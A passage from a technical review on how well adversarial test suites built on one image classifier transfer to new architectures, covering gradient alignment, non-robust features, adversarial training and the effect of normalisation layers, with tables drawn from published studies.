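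Hwang and colleagues resized the altered images when two networks expected different image sizes. Su, Zhang and colleagues found in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) that resizing alone can greatly reduce transfer. Input resolution may therefore have ranked third partly because resizing damaged the tests.

The choice of attack matters less for the ranking. On eight of the networks, SAT scores from PGD correlated at 0.98 with scores from AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. This is compatible with the huge differences between attacks that Wang and colleagues found, because a better attack can raise every rate and still leave the targets in much the same order.

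Neither study includes a state-space model, a newer kind of network that carries a running summary along the sequence of image patches, so an upgrade to one could fall anywhere in these ranges. The 13 components also leave out depth and width. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and a ResNet-50 with wider layers have identical entries on all 13, so the ranking can't show the effect of changing size. All three are in the same cluster, though, which suggests that size matters less than broader design choices.

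### Changing the depth

The older study by Su and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They built tests on each of 18 ImageNet networks and ran them on the other 17, for 306 source-and-target pairs. With I-FGSM, transfer between networks of different depths within the ResNet, DenseNet or VGG family was close to 100%, while transfer to other families was often much worse. The three ResNets are a fair test of depth because they share the same basic design and have 50, 101 and 152 layers. The DenseNets are a weaker test because one of the three also has wider layers.

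Su and colleagues' 100% figure is weak evidence about transfer at smaller perturbation budgets. They set ε to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76/255, which is nearly five times the budget in Wang and colleagues' benchmark and makes the changes easy to see. At 0.1, tests still transferred better within a family, although overall transfer was lower. In the DAmageNet experiments, which used a different set-up, ResNet-152 got only about 47% of the tests made on ResNet-50 wrong. Su and colleagues also used a single set of published weights for each network. Without retrained copies tested at the same budget, we can't tell whether moving from 50 layers to 101 loses any more tests than retraining the 50-layer network.

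VGG was the exception to the family pattern. Tests built on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred well to every other network. The researchers suggest this may be because later designs all grew out of VGG's simple stack of convolutions. The reverse did not hold for Inception-v2, whose tests worked poorly on VGG-16. A team moving from VGG to Inception would therefore keep far more of its suite than a team moving the other way.

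Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, fooling the deeper networks took only slightly larger changes to the input. A new I-FGSM search on each of the 18 networks still succeeded almost every time, even when it had to produce a particular wrong label.

### Changing the width

Experiments on width give mixed evidence about how well a suite survives an upgrade. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that tests built on a large network tend to transfer less well than tests built on a small one, provided both are accurate. If so, a team moving from a small network to a larger one starts with the kind of suite that tends to transfer better. The paper also found that tests transfer worse when the loss surface is rough, meaning that the gradient changes sharply over short distances.

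A larger target network may be harder to fool with old tests. Mądry and colleagues measured transfer between separately trained copies of a simple network, and between copies of a wider version. They chose near-identical pairs because they expected transfer to be strongest there. When they trained both copies to resist PGD, tests transferred less well between two wide networks than between two simple ones. They also found that the target's loss began to rise later and climbed less steeply along the path from a clean image to its altered version in the more resistant networks than in the weaker ones.

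That experiment widened the source and the target together, whereas an upgrade widens only the target. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) comes closer to isolating the tested network, because it varied only the number of filters in a design with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. The wider networks had smaller input gradients and held up better against attacks that follow the gradient. But tests with the CW attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, showed that the extra width had brought no real robustness. A wider network could therefore pass many old tests built with gradient attacks and still be about as easy to break as the narrower one.

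The net effect of width on a frozen suite remains unclear. One could measure it directly by running a suite built for one narrow network on both wide networks and retrained narrow ones.

### A case outside image classification

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) ran a transfer experiment on neural operators, networks that learn to approximate a slow physics simulation. These networks predict the flow inside a heat exchanger of a kind relevant to nuclear reactors. The 102 input numbers are the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat flux at 100 points along a wall. The output is the pressure and velocity at 3,977 points. Four networks of different design all had errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on ordinary inputs.

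The attack needs no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate changes, recombines the best and repeats for up to 150 rounds. In the transfer experiment, each test altered one of the 102 inputs, and a network failed if its predicted flow changed by more than 30%. The table gives the percentage of tests each network failed, for tests built on each of the four networks. The last column gives the success rate of a fresh single-input search on the same network, over all 310 samples in the main experiment.

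| Network tested | MIMONet's tests | NOMAD's tests | POD-DeepONet's tests | S-DeepONet's tests | Fresh search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 12.5 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 9.4 |
| NOMAD | 12.5 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| POD-DeepONet | 25.0 | 18.2 | 11.8 | 6.4 | 24.5 |
| S-DeepONet | 25.0 | 36.4 | 11.8 | 83.0 | 17.1 |

Tests built on S-DeepONet made it fail 83% of the time, but they made the other designs fail only 2% to 6% of the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that weaknesses are mostly specific to each architecture, and that a group of different networks would therefore be hard to fool all at once.

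The rest of the table doesn't support this very well. MIMONet's tests worked twice as often on S-DeepONet as on MIMONet itself, and NOMAD's worked four times as often on S-DeepONet as on NOMAD. The counts are also tiny. The experiment drew on 50 samples, and the percentages fit suites of 8, 11, 17 and 47 tests, so MIMONet's 12.5% is probably one failure in 8 tests. The researchers describe the stored attacks as successful, but successful attacks should score 100% on the network they were built against, so the researchers may have used a looser standard when they built them. The 83% is also hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where a fresh search pushed S-DeepONet past the 30% limit on only 17.1% of samples.

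Even the low rates for S-DeepONet's tests on the other designs are less striking when compared with a fresh search. Almost no single-input change can push NOMAD past the limit. A search aimed directly at NOMAD succeeded 8.6% of the time, about twice the 4.3% rate for S-DeepONet's tests.

Roy and colleagues attribute the low transfer to S-DeepONet's recurrent encoder, which reads the 100 heat-flux values in order and gives the last few an outsized effect. They also estimated how many inputs each network is effectively sensitive to, using $d_{\mathrm{eff}} = (\sum_i s_i)^2 / \sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is the output's sensitivity to input $i$. This number was about 1 for POD-DeepONet, 4 for S-DeepONet and 32 for the other two, so designs with nearly equal accuracy can have very different weak points. But the encoder can't be the whole explanation, because about 79% of the successful single-input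 attacks on S-DeepONet changed the fluid's speed or temperature, the same two inputs involved in every successful single-input attack on the other designs.

Part of the 30% may be correct responses rather than failures, because Roy and colleagues compared each prediction with the network's own prediction for the original input and did not simulate the altered one. An altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but faster incoming fluid changes the flow in a heat exchanger, so the correct prediction changes too.

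By the same measure, the networks that passed S-DeepONet's tests were still vulnerable. NOMAD passed about 96% of those tests, but a new search that could alter ten inputs pushed it past the limit on 62.3% of samples.

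## Why do tests built on one network fool another?

A stored test works on a new network if the change that raised the old network's loss also raises the new one's loss far enough to alter its answer. For small changes, this depends mostly on the two networks' input gradients. Let $g_{old}$ and $g_{new}$ be those gradients at the clean image $x$, and let $\delta$ be the stored change. Close to $x$, the new network's loss is nearly a straight-line function of the change:

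$$L_{new}(x+\delta) \approx L_{new}(x) + \delta \cdot g_{new}$$

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. FGSM, the one-step attack, sets $\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{old})$, so the new network's loss rises by about

$$\Delta L_{new} \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{old,i})\; g_{new,i}$$

The stored test's change to a pixel raises the new network's loss where the two networks' gradients have the same sign and lowers it where the signs differ. If the signs match at every pixel, the stored test raises the loss as much as a fresh FGSM attack on the new network would.

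### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image has four pixels, a classifier chooses between two labels, and ε is 0.1. The old network's gradient is (3, −2, 1, −2), so the stored test changes the pixels by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). Every network in the table has a loss of 0.2 on the clean image, so it gives the true label a probability of 82%. With two labels, a network gets the answer wrong once its loss passes 0.69.

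| Network | Input gradient | Cosine with old gradient | Loss on stored test | Loss on fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old network | (3, −2, 1, −2) | 1.00 | 1.0 (fails) | 1.0 (fails) |
| Old design, retrained | (2, −3, 1, −2) | 0.94 | 1.0 (fails) | 1.0 (fails) |
| New design A | (3, −1, −2, −2) | 0.72 | 0.6 (passes) | 1.0 (fails) |
| New design B | (2, 3, −1, −2) | 0.17 | 0.2 (passes) | 1.0 (fails) |

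The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. All four gradients are the same length, and a fresh attack succeeds on all four networks. The stored test stops working on designs A and B only because their gradients point in different directions from the original network's. Doubling the budget to 0.2 would make the test work again on A but not on B, where the four contributions cancel.

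In a real image, a small cosine can be enough to fool the new network. Two unrelated directions among 150,528 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude, which is why random noise does so little. If a fresh attack on the new network needs a budget of only 1/255, a stored test with a budget of 16/255 can succeed with a sixteenth of the maximum effect. This assumes that the loss rises linearly, which becomes less realistic as the change grows.

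### Gradient size, alignment and a bumpy loss

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same result for attacks that limit the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel. The formula then splits into separate factors:

$$\Delta L_{new} \approx \varepsilon \, \lVert g_{new} \rVert \cos\theta$$

Here $\lVert g_{new} \rVert$ is the length of the new network's gradient and θ is the angle between the two networks' gradients. The length determines the most damage an attack of that size could do, and cos θ is the fraction of that damage the old network's test does.

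They added a third factor, the variability of the source network's loss. If retraining the source on a fresh sample of data would greatly change its loss around an image, an attack may reach a peak in the loss that exists only in that network. They measured this variability as the variance of the loss at a given point across sources trained on different samples.

To test all three factors, they used pictures of the digits 8 and 9 and six kinds of classifier, including small neural networks, support vector machines and random forests (collections of decision trees). They trained a simpler and a more complex version of each kind, with separate sets of 5,900 pictures for sources and targets, and repeated the experiment ten times. Simpler targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Simpler sources had less variable losses and produced tests that transferred better, even when the sources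 were trained on only a fifth of their data. When two classifiers' gradients were better aligned, the attacks on them were more alike, and tests built on one came closer to causing as many errors in the other as a direct attack would. Classifiers that detect Android malware showed broadly the same patterns.

Demontis and colleagues found that gradient size is comparable only within one kind of classifier, so it is hard to use when the architecture changes. One logistic classifier had the largest gradients in the study but wasn't the easiest to fool. Alignment doesn't have this problem, since it compares two particular networks. But the neural networks in the study had only two hidden layers, so we can infer little from it about how far alignment falls between, say, a ResNet and a transformer.

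Gradients can't fully explain this either. A random forest has no useful input gradient, yet tests built on most of the other digit classifiers fooled the forests with small changes. In one tree, a pixel value above 0.002 was enough to make the answer "8", and an attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The attack changed nearly every pixel, so it was likely to cross a threshold like this in every tree. The malware attack changed only a few inputs, and the forests resisted it much better.

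### How many directions do two networks share?

A network usually has many directions in which a small change causes an error, so the old and new networks can share some even if their gradients differ. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated how many. Suppose an attack needs only a fraction α of the largest loss increase available at its budget. They proved that the number of mutually perpendicular directions that achieve this is

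$$k = \min\left\{\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\; d\right\}$$

where $d$ is the number of input values and the half-brackets mean rounding down. If a fifth of the maximum is enough, there are 25 such directions. The straight-line approximation applies here too, so the researchers checked each direction on the actual networks. They used handwritten digits and two pairs of networks. In the fully connected pair, the target had more layers than the source. The convolutional pair differed in the number and size of its filters, among other things.

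| Average per image | Fully connected pair | Convolutional pair |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fool the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Of these, directions that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures of the directions that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

The fully connected networks shared 56% of the directions and the convolutional ones 15%, but most random mixtures of the directions still fooled the second convolutional network. A low count of shared directions therefore doesn't imply a low transfer rate. The changes were large, with a total length of 5, which is equivalent to moving each of the 784 pixels by about 18% of its range. No retrained copy of either source network was tested, so we don't know how much of the loss came from architecture.

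Later evidence for a small shared space is more limited. *PubDef* (2023) collected 264 adversarial versions of a photograph, built on various public networks, and checked whether a few directions accounted for most of the variation among them. Plots for three photographs gave some support for this when the source networks were adversarially trained.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image has to move before a network changes its answer. The average distance was 1.64 in the direction of an attack on one digit-recognition network, and a second network changed its answer an average of only 0.32 away from that point. An attack of length 5 goes well past both points. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network was adversarially trained, which was still too small to stop most tests from fooling it. This suggests that tests that barely fool the old network are the most likely to stop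 working after an upgrade.

Some image changes fool classifiers without being built on any network. For the digits 3 and 7, the researchers moved each picture a fixed distance away from the average of its own class and towards the average of the other. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. The direction came entirely from the data, so the classifiers shared this weakness just from learning the same task.

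But tests don't always transfer. Tramèr and colleagues marked two central pixels in every picture of a 3 or a 7. In a 3, one pixel was positive and the other negative, while in a 7 both had the same sign. A linear classifier can't use this mark, because neither pixel alone predicts the label. A quadratic classifier can multiply the two values and predict the label perfectly. Before the mark was added, more than 60% of tests transferred between the two classifiers. Afterwards, ordinary attacks still fooled the linear classifier, and changing the signs of the marked pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither kind of test worked on the other classifier. The two had learned different things from the same training data. The mark is artificial, though, and the researchers left open whether any real dataset contains something similar.

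### Faint patterns that predict the label

For ordinary photographs, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that separately trained networks do learn many of the same things, including patterns too faint for people to notice. They defined a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

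$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot \phi(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the data. A robust feature stays useful even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot \phi(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but not under attack. A dog's overall shape is probably robust, while a faint texture common in dog photographs may not be. Ordinary training rewards any feature that improves accuracy, so it doesn't favor the shape over the texture. If the old and new networks have both learned the texture, a change that reverses it can fool them both.

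Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training networks on images whose labels look wrong. They made a small change to each CIFAR-10 training image that led a standard network to give it a different label, then stored the image under that label. In one version, the new label depended on the original class, so every dog might be labeled "cat" while still looking like a dog to a person. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

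The new network got 43.7% of them right, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original data. Guessing would give 10%, and a network that had learned the visible shapes would do worse than that, because it would call real dogs cats. The new network must therefore have learned from the small changes, so they must have contained patterns that really do predict the label. When the labels were chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 64.4% in the first experiment and 87.9% with random labels.

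This helps explain transfer, because a change that contains real information about a class can affect other networks too. To test this, the researchers built a relabelled set with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. The better an architecture learned from this set, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. Five architectures is a small sample, but the experiment resembles an upgrade. It suggests that old tests remain useful longest when the new architecture is good at learning the faint patterns that the old one used.

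### Adversarial examples that don't transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that other adversarial examples contain no such patterns. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 to attack and ten more copies with different random seeds. The attack looked for a change that made the first network, $f$, choose a particular wrong label, $t$, while the copies, $f_i$, kept the true label, $y$. It minimised

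$$L(f(x), t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i(x), y)$$

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD tests produced the chosen label 99.6% of the time on the attacked network and 52.1% of the time on a freshly trained ResNet-18. Tests from the new method produced it 98.6% of the time on the attacked network and 0.8% on the fresh one. The fresh network was not one of the ten copies, so the method had found weaknesses that were mostly specific to the attacked network's weights.

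Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on relabelled images from ordinary PGD got 23.7% of normal photographs right, but one trained on the non-transferring images got only 2.5%. The second network had learned the visible shapes and attached the wrong labels to them, as a person would. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and pointed out that it strengthens the link they had drawn between transfer and learnable features. They had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from such features.

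The definition of a non-robust feature is still disputed. Nakkiran thinks it is empty, because for any robust feature one can invent a non-robust function that agrees with it on all real data. Which of these functions count as features then depends on the networks under consideration. In one experiment, Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the examples deliberately mislabelled. A simple linear rule would withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But the network memorised the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 could then flip its answer on almost any image, even though it had not learned a subtle pattern from the data.

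*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common these one-network weaknesses are in normal attacks, using four retrained copies of the attacked network. The researchers averaged the copies' output probabilities for an image before and after the attack, measured how much the average moved, and divided that by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means that the attack also changed the copies' outputs substantially. A score near 0 means that it affected almost only the attacked network, which the researchers call an adversarial bug.

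The next table shows the percentage of successful attacks with scores below 0.1, for ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10. Sharpness-aware training is designed to find weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
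| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5 |

On the ordinary network, most attacks that succeed with the smallest budget are bugs, but almost none are at 8/255. Reversing a predictive pattern takes a bigger change, on average about 3/255 for the ordinary network and 13/255 for the adversarially trained one. A suite built with a very small budget may therefore lose many of its tests even when a team only retrains the same design.

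The score is based on transfer, so using it to prove that bugs don't transfer would be circular. Crawford and colleagues have some separate evidence that bugs are different. They randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images, as they had done with images during training. About 95% of ordinary PGD examples still fooled the attacked network, but about 86% of examples built not to transfer went back to their original label. The loss also dips sharply around a bug, which fits the idea that a bug comes from a peculiarity in one network's weights.

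A low share of bugs doesn't guarantee that tests will work on another network. With a budget of 8/255, nearly all of Crawford and colleagues' attacks had some effect on the retrained copies, but in Nakkiran's experiment only about half of the tests with that budget produced the chosen label on a retrained network. The copies in both studies had the same architecture as the attacked network. If every ResNet-50 learned a pattern that no transformer uses, changes to that pattern would get a high score and still fail to transfer to a transformer. The marked digits are an extreme case, since any retrained quadratic classifier could learn the mark but a linear one never could.

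### Training for resistance makes networks more alike

Adversarial training discourages a network from using patterns that small changes can reverse. This leaves fewer useful features, so different architectures may end up relying on the same ones. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) found this overlap in *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all*. To compare two networks, they altered an unrelated image until one network's internal activity matched its activity on a target photograph. The altered image then contained the features that this network uses and few others. The researchers then checked whether a second network also responded to the altered image as it did to the target.

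Features tend to occur together in photographs, so two networks can look similar even when one responds to a dog's ears and the other to its fur. According to a companion post, *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, the average similarity between ordinary architectures was 0.67 on normal photographs but much lower on the altered images. Similarity rose as the networks became more resistant to attack. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 for two ResNets and two VGGs. After adversarial training, the different architectures ignored largely the same changes to an image.

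Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with more datasets and four measures of similarity. On images altered to isolate each network's features, similarity rose with resistance on every dataset. On normal photographs, it rose consistently only for the full ImageNet set. The networks' labels for normal photographs agreed less often as resistance increased. Much of this disagreement came from the last layer, which turns features into labels, and retraining only that layer made the labels agree more often. Resistant networks therefore seem to share features but don't always assign the same labels.

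*Defense That Attacks* has the most direct evidence on test suites. It compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four small source networks: a DenseNet, an EfficientNet, a MobileNet and a vision transformer. Each version supplied 2,000 altered ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, for testing eight larger target networks. The paper reports the targets' accuracy on these images. The ordinary targets averaged 78.3% on clean images and the adversarially trained ones 64.3%, so the last column adjusts for that difference.

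| Source → target | Accuracy on the tests | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 32.9% | 58% |
| Adversarially trained → ordinary | 26.6% | 66% |
| Ordinary → adversarially trained | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained → adversarially trained | 13.2% | 80% |

Adversarially trained networks lost only a quarter of their accuracy on tests from ordinary networks, but they lost four-fifths on tests from each other.

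These networks may be alike or different in more than architecture. The researchers trained the resistant convolutional networks themselves with one recipe, but used published weights from a public library for the ordinary networks. Similar training could account for some of the very high transfer among resistant networks.

Tests built on adversarially trained networks usually fool ordinary networks better than tests built on ordinary ones, but this advantage also depends on how different the two designs are. It held for 27 of the 32 pairs, and the clearest exceptions were upgrades within a family. Tests from an ordinary DenseNet-121 cut the larger DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, while tests from the adversarially trained version cut it to 12.0%. For EfficientNet-B0 and the larger B7, the figures were 14.4% and 22.9%. The small and large vision transformers followed the same pattern. Networks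 in the same family probably share fine details that ordinary attacks can use, while tests for a more distant design have to rely on broader features.

### Predictions for a change of architecture alone

Suppose a team changes only the architecture and keeps the training data and recipe the same. If the gradient account is right, the suite should gradually become less effective as alignment falls, and tests with larger budgets should hold up better. The team can measure alignment by comparing the two networks' gradients on the clean originals. Running the stored tests takes even less compute, so alignment is more useful for explaining a low transfer rate than for predicting one. The team also can't use alignment to determine in advance whether a new stem will matter more than a new activation function.

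If the two networks' decision boundaries stay close together, tests that went well past the old boundary should still fool the new network, while tests that barely crossed it should be the first to stop working. Minimum-change attacks such as CW would then produce poor long-term test suites unless the team deliberately made larger changes to the inputs.

The feature account gives more reason to expect old tests to keep finding faults, since the same faint patterns are still in the training data. In early digit experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, changing the training data reduced transfer more than changing the layer sizes, which fits this account. But identical data can't be enough, because Hwang and colleagues found far less transfer between architectures than between retrained copies of one, even after leaving out architectures with extra training data. Training recipes account for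 part of that gap, but the architecture probably also affects which patterns a network learns. Batch normalisation may be one such influence, as some researchers claim it pushes networks towards non-robust features.

Bugs should mostly disappear with any new set of weights, even if the architecture stays the same. They therefore can't explain why a new architecture passes more tests than retrained copies of the old one. If that gap remains when both architectures are trained on the same data with the same recipe, the new one has probably learned different features or uses the same ones differently. The gap should be smaller when both are adversarially trained, because their features then tend to be more alike.

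## What does changing the normalisation layers do to old tests?

Normalisation layers are one of the few components that researchers have added or removed while leaving most of the network unchanged. In the one experiment that covers both adding and removing them, tests built on networks without normalisation kept about four-fifths of their effect on networks that had it, but tests built on a normalised network kept only slightly more than half of theirs on networks without it.

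### How the layers work

Inside a convolutional network, an image becomes a stack of channels, each of which is a grid of numbers. A normalisation layer replaces each number $z$ with

$$\tilde{z} = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + \beta$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a set of numbers that includes $z$, and the small constant $c$ prevents division by zero. The network learns a scale γ and a shift β for each channel. *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) defines the four common types with one formula of this kind, because they differ only in which numbers are used to compute the mean and variance.

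| Type | Numbers that supply the mean and variance |
|---|---|
| Batch | One channel, at every position, in every image of the batch |
| Layer | All channels, at every position, in one image |
| Group | Some of the channels, at every position, in one image |
| Instance | One channel, at every position, in one image |

In a transformer, layer normalisation usually works on one image patch at a time. After training, batch normalisation uses stored averages instead of the current batch, so a test's result doesn't depend on the other images. If a team leaves the network in training mode, shuffling the suite can change the results.

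Normalisation also makes weak signals stronger. A channel with the values 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 comes out almost the same as one with the values 2, 4 and 6. This may help a network learn faint patterns, including ones that an attack can easily reverse.

### Normalised networks are easier to attack directly

*Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2021) compares networks with and without batch normalisation layers. The table gives its results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in percent. The PGD attack could change each image by an overall length of at most 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

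| Normalisation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 28.0 |
| Batch | 76.5 | 19.5 |
| Group | 74.7 | 20.3 |
| Layer | 71.1 | 17.4 |
| Instance | 68.0 | 13.7 |

All four types also reduced accuracy under attack in the six other combinations of network and dataset the researchers tested. The layer-normalised ResNet-50 is the most informative case. Its clean accuracy was almost the same as that of the network without normalisation, so its lower accuracy under attack can't simply be a side effect of higher clean accuracy.

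The budget in this experiment was so small that, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, it would change each value by about a sixth of the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. When Benz and colleagues allowed every value to change by 1/255, the ResNet-50 kept 2.2% accuracy without normalisation and 0.5% with batch normalisation. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise found almost no resistance in a normaliser-free ResNet-50 trained only on clean images. A fresh search with an ordinary budget should therefore succeed about as often after normalisation is removed as it did before.

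Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, 2019) mostly used VGG networks, because VGG was developed independently of batch normalisation and works without it. They repeated their smaller experiments with several seeds. On CIFAR-10, adding batch normalisation to an eight-layer VGG raised clean accuracy from 87.9% to 88.7% but cut accuracy under PGD from 52.9% to 35.7%. Accuracy under random noise also fell, from 79% to 73%. A wide residual network lost 11 points under the same noise. The noise control is therefore especially important when a new version adds batch normalisation.

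One-step attacks give the opposite result. On CIFAR-10, Benz and colleagues found that VGG-16's accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 4/255 was 23.3% without batch normalisation and 51.3% with it. Under PGD with a budget of 1/255, adding batch normalisation lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 56.1%. They explain that the gradient of a normalised network changes direction more quickly, so a single long step based on the starting gradient works badly. If a team adds batch normalisation and regenerates an FGSM suite, the new network can look much more resistant even though it is easier to fool.

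### Tests from networks without normalisation transfer better

Benz and colleagues then built one set of tests on a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation and another on a ResNet-50 without it, and ran both on other ImageNet networks. DI-FGSM is a version of I-FGSM that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. The figures are failure rates in percent.

| Target | I-FGSM, source with batch norm | I-FGSM, source without | DI-FGSM, source with batch norm | DI-FGSM, source without |
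|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 80.1 | 94.3 | 98.1 | 99.1 |
| VGG-19 | 71.6 | 87.0 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 86.2 | 95.5 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 73.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 34.2 | 72.1 | 59.8 | 90.3 |
| Average of these five | 69.1 | 88.7 | 89.4 | 96.4 |

The paper's own I-FGSM averages are 74.2% and 90.3% because they include ResNet-50 as a sixth target. The normalised source scores 100% on ResNet-50, but that is a white-box attack on itself. Excluding ResNet-50 widens the gap between the averages from about 16 points to almost 20.

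The source without normalisation scores 98.6% in the same column, which may be a real transfer result. In the matching CIFAR-10 table, only the normalised source's 100% has an asterisk, which suggests that the target in both rows is the normalised network. If so, almost every test built on the plain ResNet-50 still worked on the version with batch normalisation. But the paper gives no perturbation budget for these tables, and a large budget would help explain such high rates.

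A better attack, DI-FGSM, shrinks the average gap to 7 points, partly because most of the rates are already near 100%. On Inception-v3, where the rates have more room to rise, the gap shrinks only from 38 points to 31.

### Adding and removing normalisation are different updates

Almost all of the targets in that table are normalised designs, so it can't show what happens when a team removes normalisation. Galloway and colleagues tested both directions, using published VGG networks with and without normalisation. They used a ten-step I-FGSM attack to build tests from 2,048 ImageNet images, with each version of VGG-11 as the source. The next table gives each target's accuracy on these tests in percent, so a lower number means the suite found more faults.

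| VGG-11 source | Target | VGG-11 | VGG-13 | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without batch norm | Without | 1.2 (itself) | 37.8 | 43.8 | 47.9 |
| Without batch norm | With (added) | 42.4 | 42.9 | 49.6 | 53.8 |
| With batch norm | With | 0.3 (itself) | 45.0 | 54.1 | 58.7 |
| With batch norm | Without (removed) | 58.8 | 58.2 | 61.6 | 64.4 |

When batch normalisation is added to VGG-11, with no other change to the architecture, the new version gets 42.4% of the old tests right. When it is removed, the new version gets 58.8% right. The table has no retrained VGG-11, so we can't tell how much of either figure comes from new weights alone. The deeper targets offer a rough control, because each has one version that matches the source's normalisation and one that doesn't.

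The targets' clean accuracies also differ slightly. Benz and colleagues report them for the VGG-16 and VGG-19 from the same library, so we can estimate the share of clean accuracy that each suite removes. On VGG-16, the suite from the plain VGG-11 removes 39% if the target is plain and 32% if it is normalised, while the suite from the normalised VGG-11 removes 14% if the target is plain and 26% if it is normalised. On VGG-19, the plain VGG-11's suite removes 34% from the plain target and 28% from the normalised one, and the normalised VGG-11's suite removes 11% and 21%, respectively.

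The source network without normalisation produced better tests, even for normalised targets. Galloway and colleagues' figures show that pairing a normalised source with a normalised target did 2.1 to 4.9 points worse, although their wording suggests a small benefit. Their evidence comes from one pair of source networks, and the library didn't publish the training settings, so the two versions may differ in more than normalisation.

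*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trained a generator to produce targeted attacks against DenseNets and ResNets. These attacks fooled VGGs with batch normalisation more often than VGGs without it, and the paper concludes that batch normalisation makes a network more vulnerable. But DenseNets and ResNets normally use batch normalisation too, so the attacks may have worked better on those VGGs because they resembled the source networks. In Galloway and colleagues' table, tests from the plain VGG-11 likewise did more damage to plain targets than to normalised ones.

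### Local gradient similarity and non-robust features

Benz and colleagues argue that normalisation shifts a network towards non-robust features, the predictive patterns that a small change can reverse. To look for this shift separately from accuracy, they used a measure called local input gradient similarity (LIGS):

$$\mathrm{LIGS} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\nu}\left[\frac{\nabla_x L(x)\cdot \nabla_x L(x+\nu)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x)\rVert\;\lVert\nabla_x L(x+\nu)\rVert}\right]$$

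$\nu$ is a small random change, usually Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The measure is the same cosine as in gradient alignment, but it compares one network's gradients at two nearby points instead of two networks' gradients at one point. A value near 1 means the gradient's direction hardly changes over a short distance.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, LIGS stayed close to 1 throughout adversarial training. In ordinary training it was much lower and fell as training went on. All four types of normalisation lowered it further, while changes to depth, width, activation function and skip connections had little effect on its final value. ResNets trained with Fixup, a way of setting the initial weights that makes batch normalisation unnecessary, had almost the same clean accuracy but higher LIGS.

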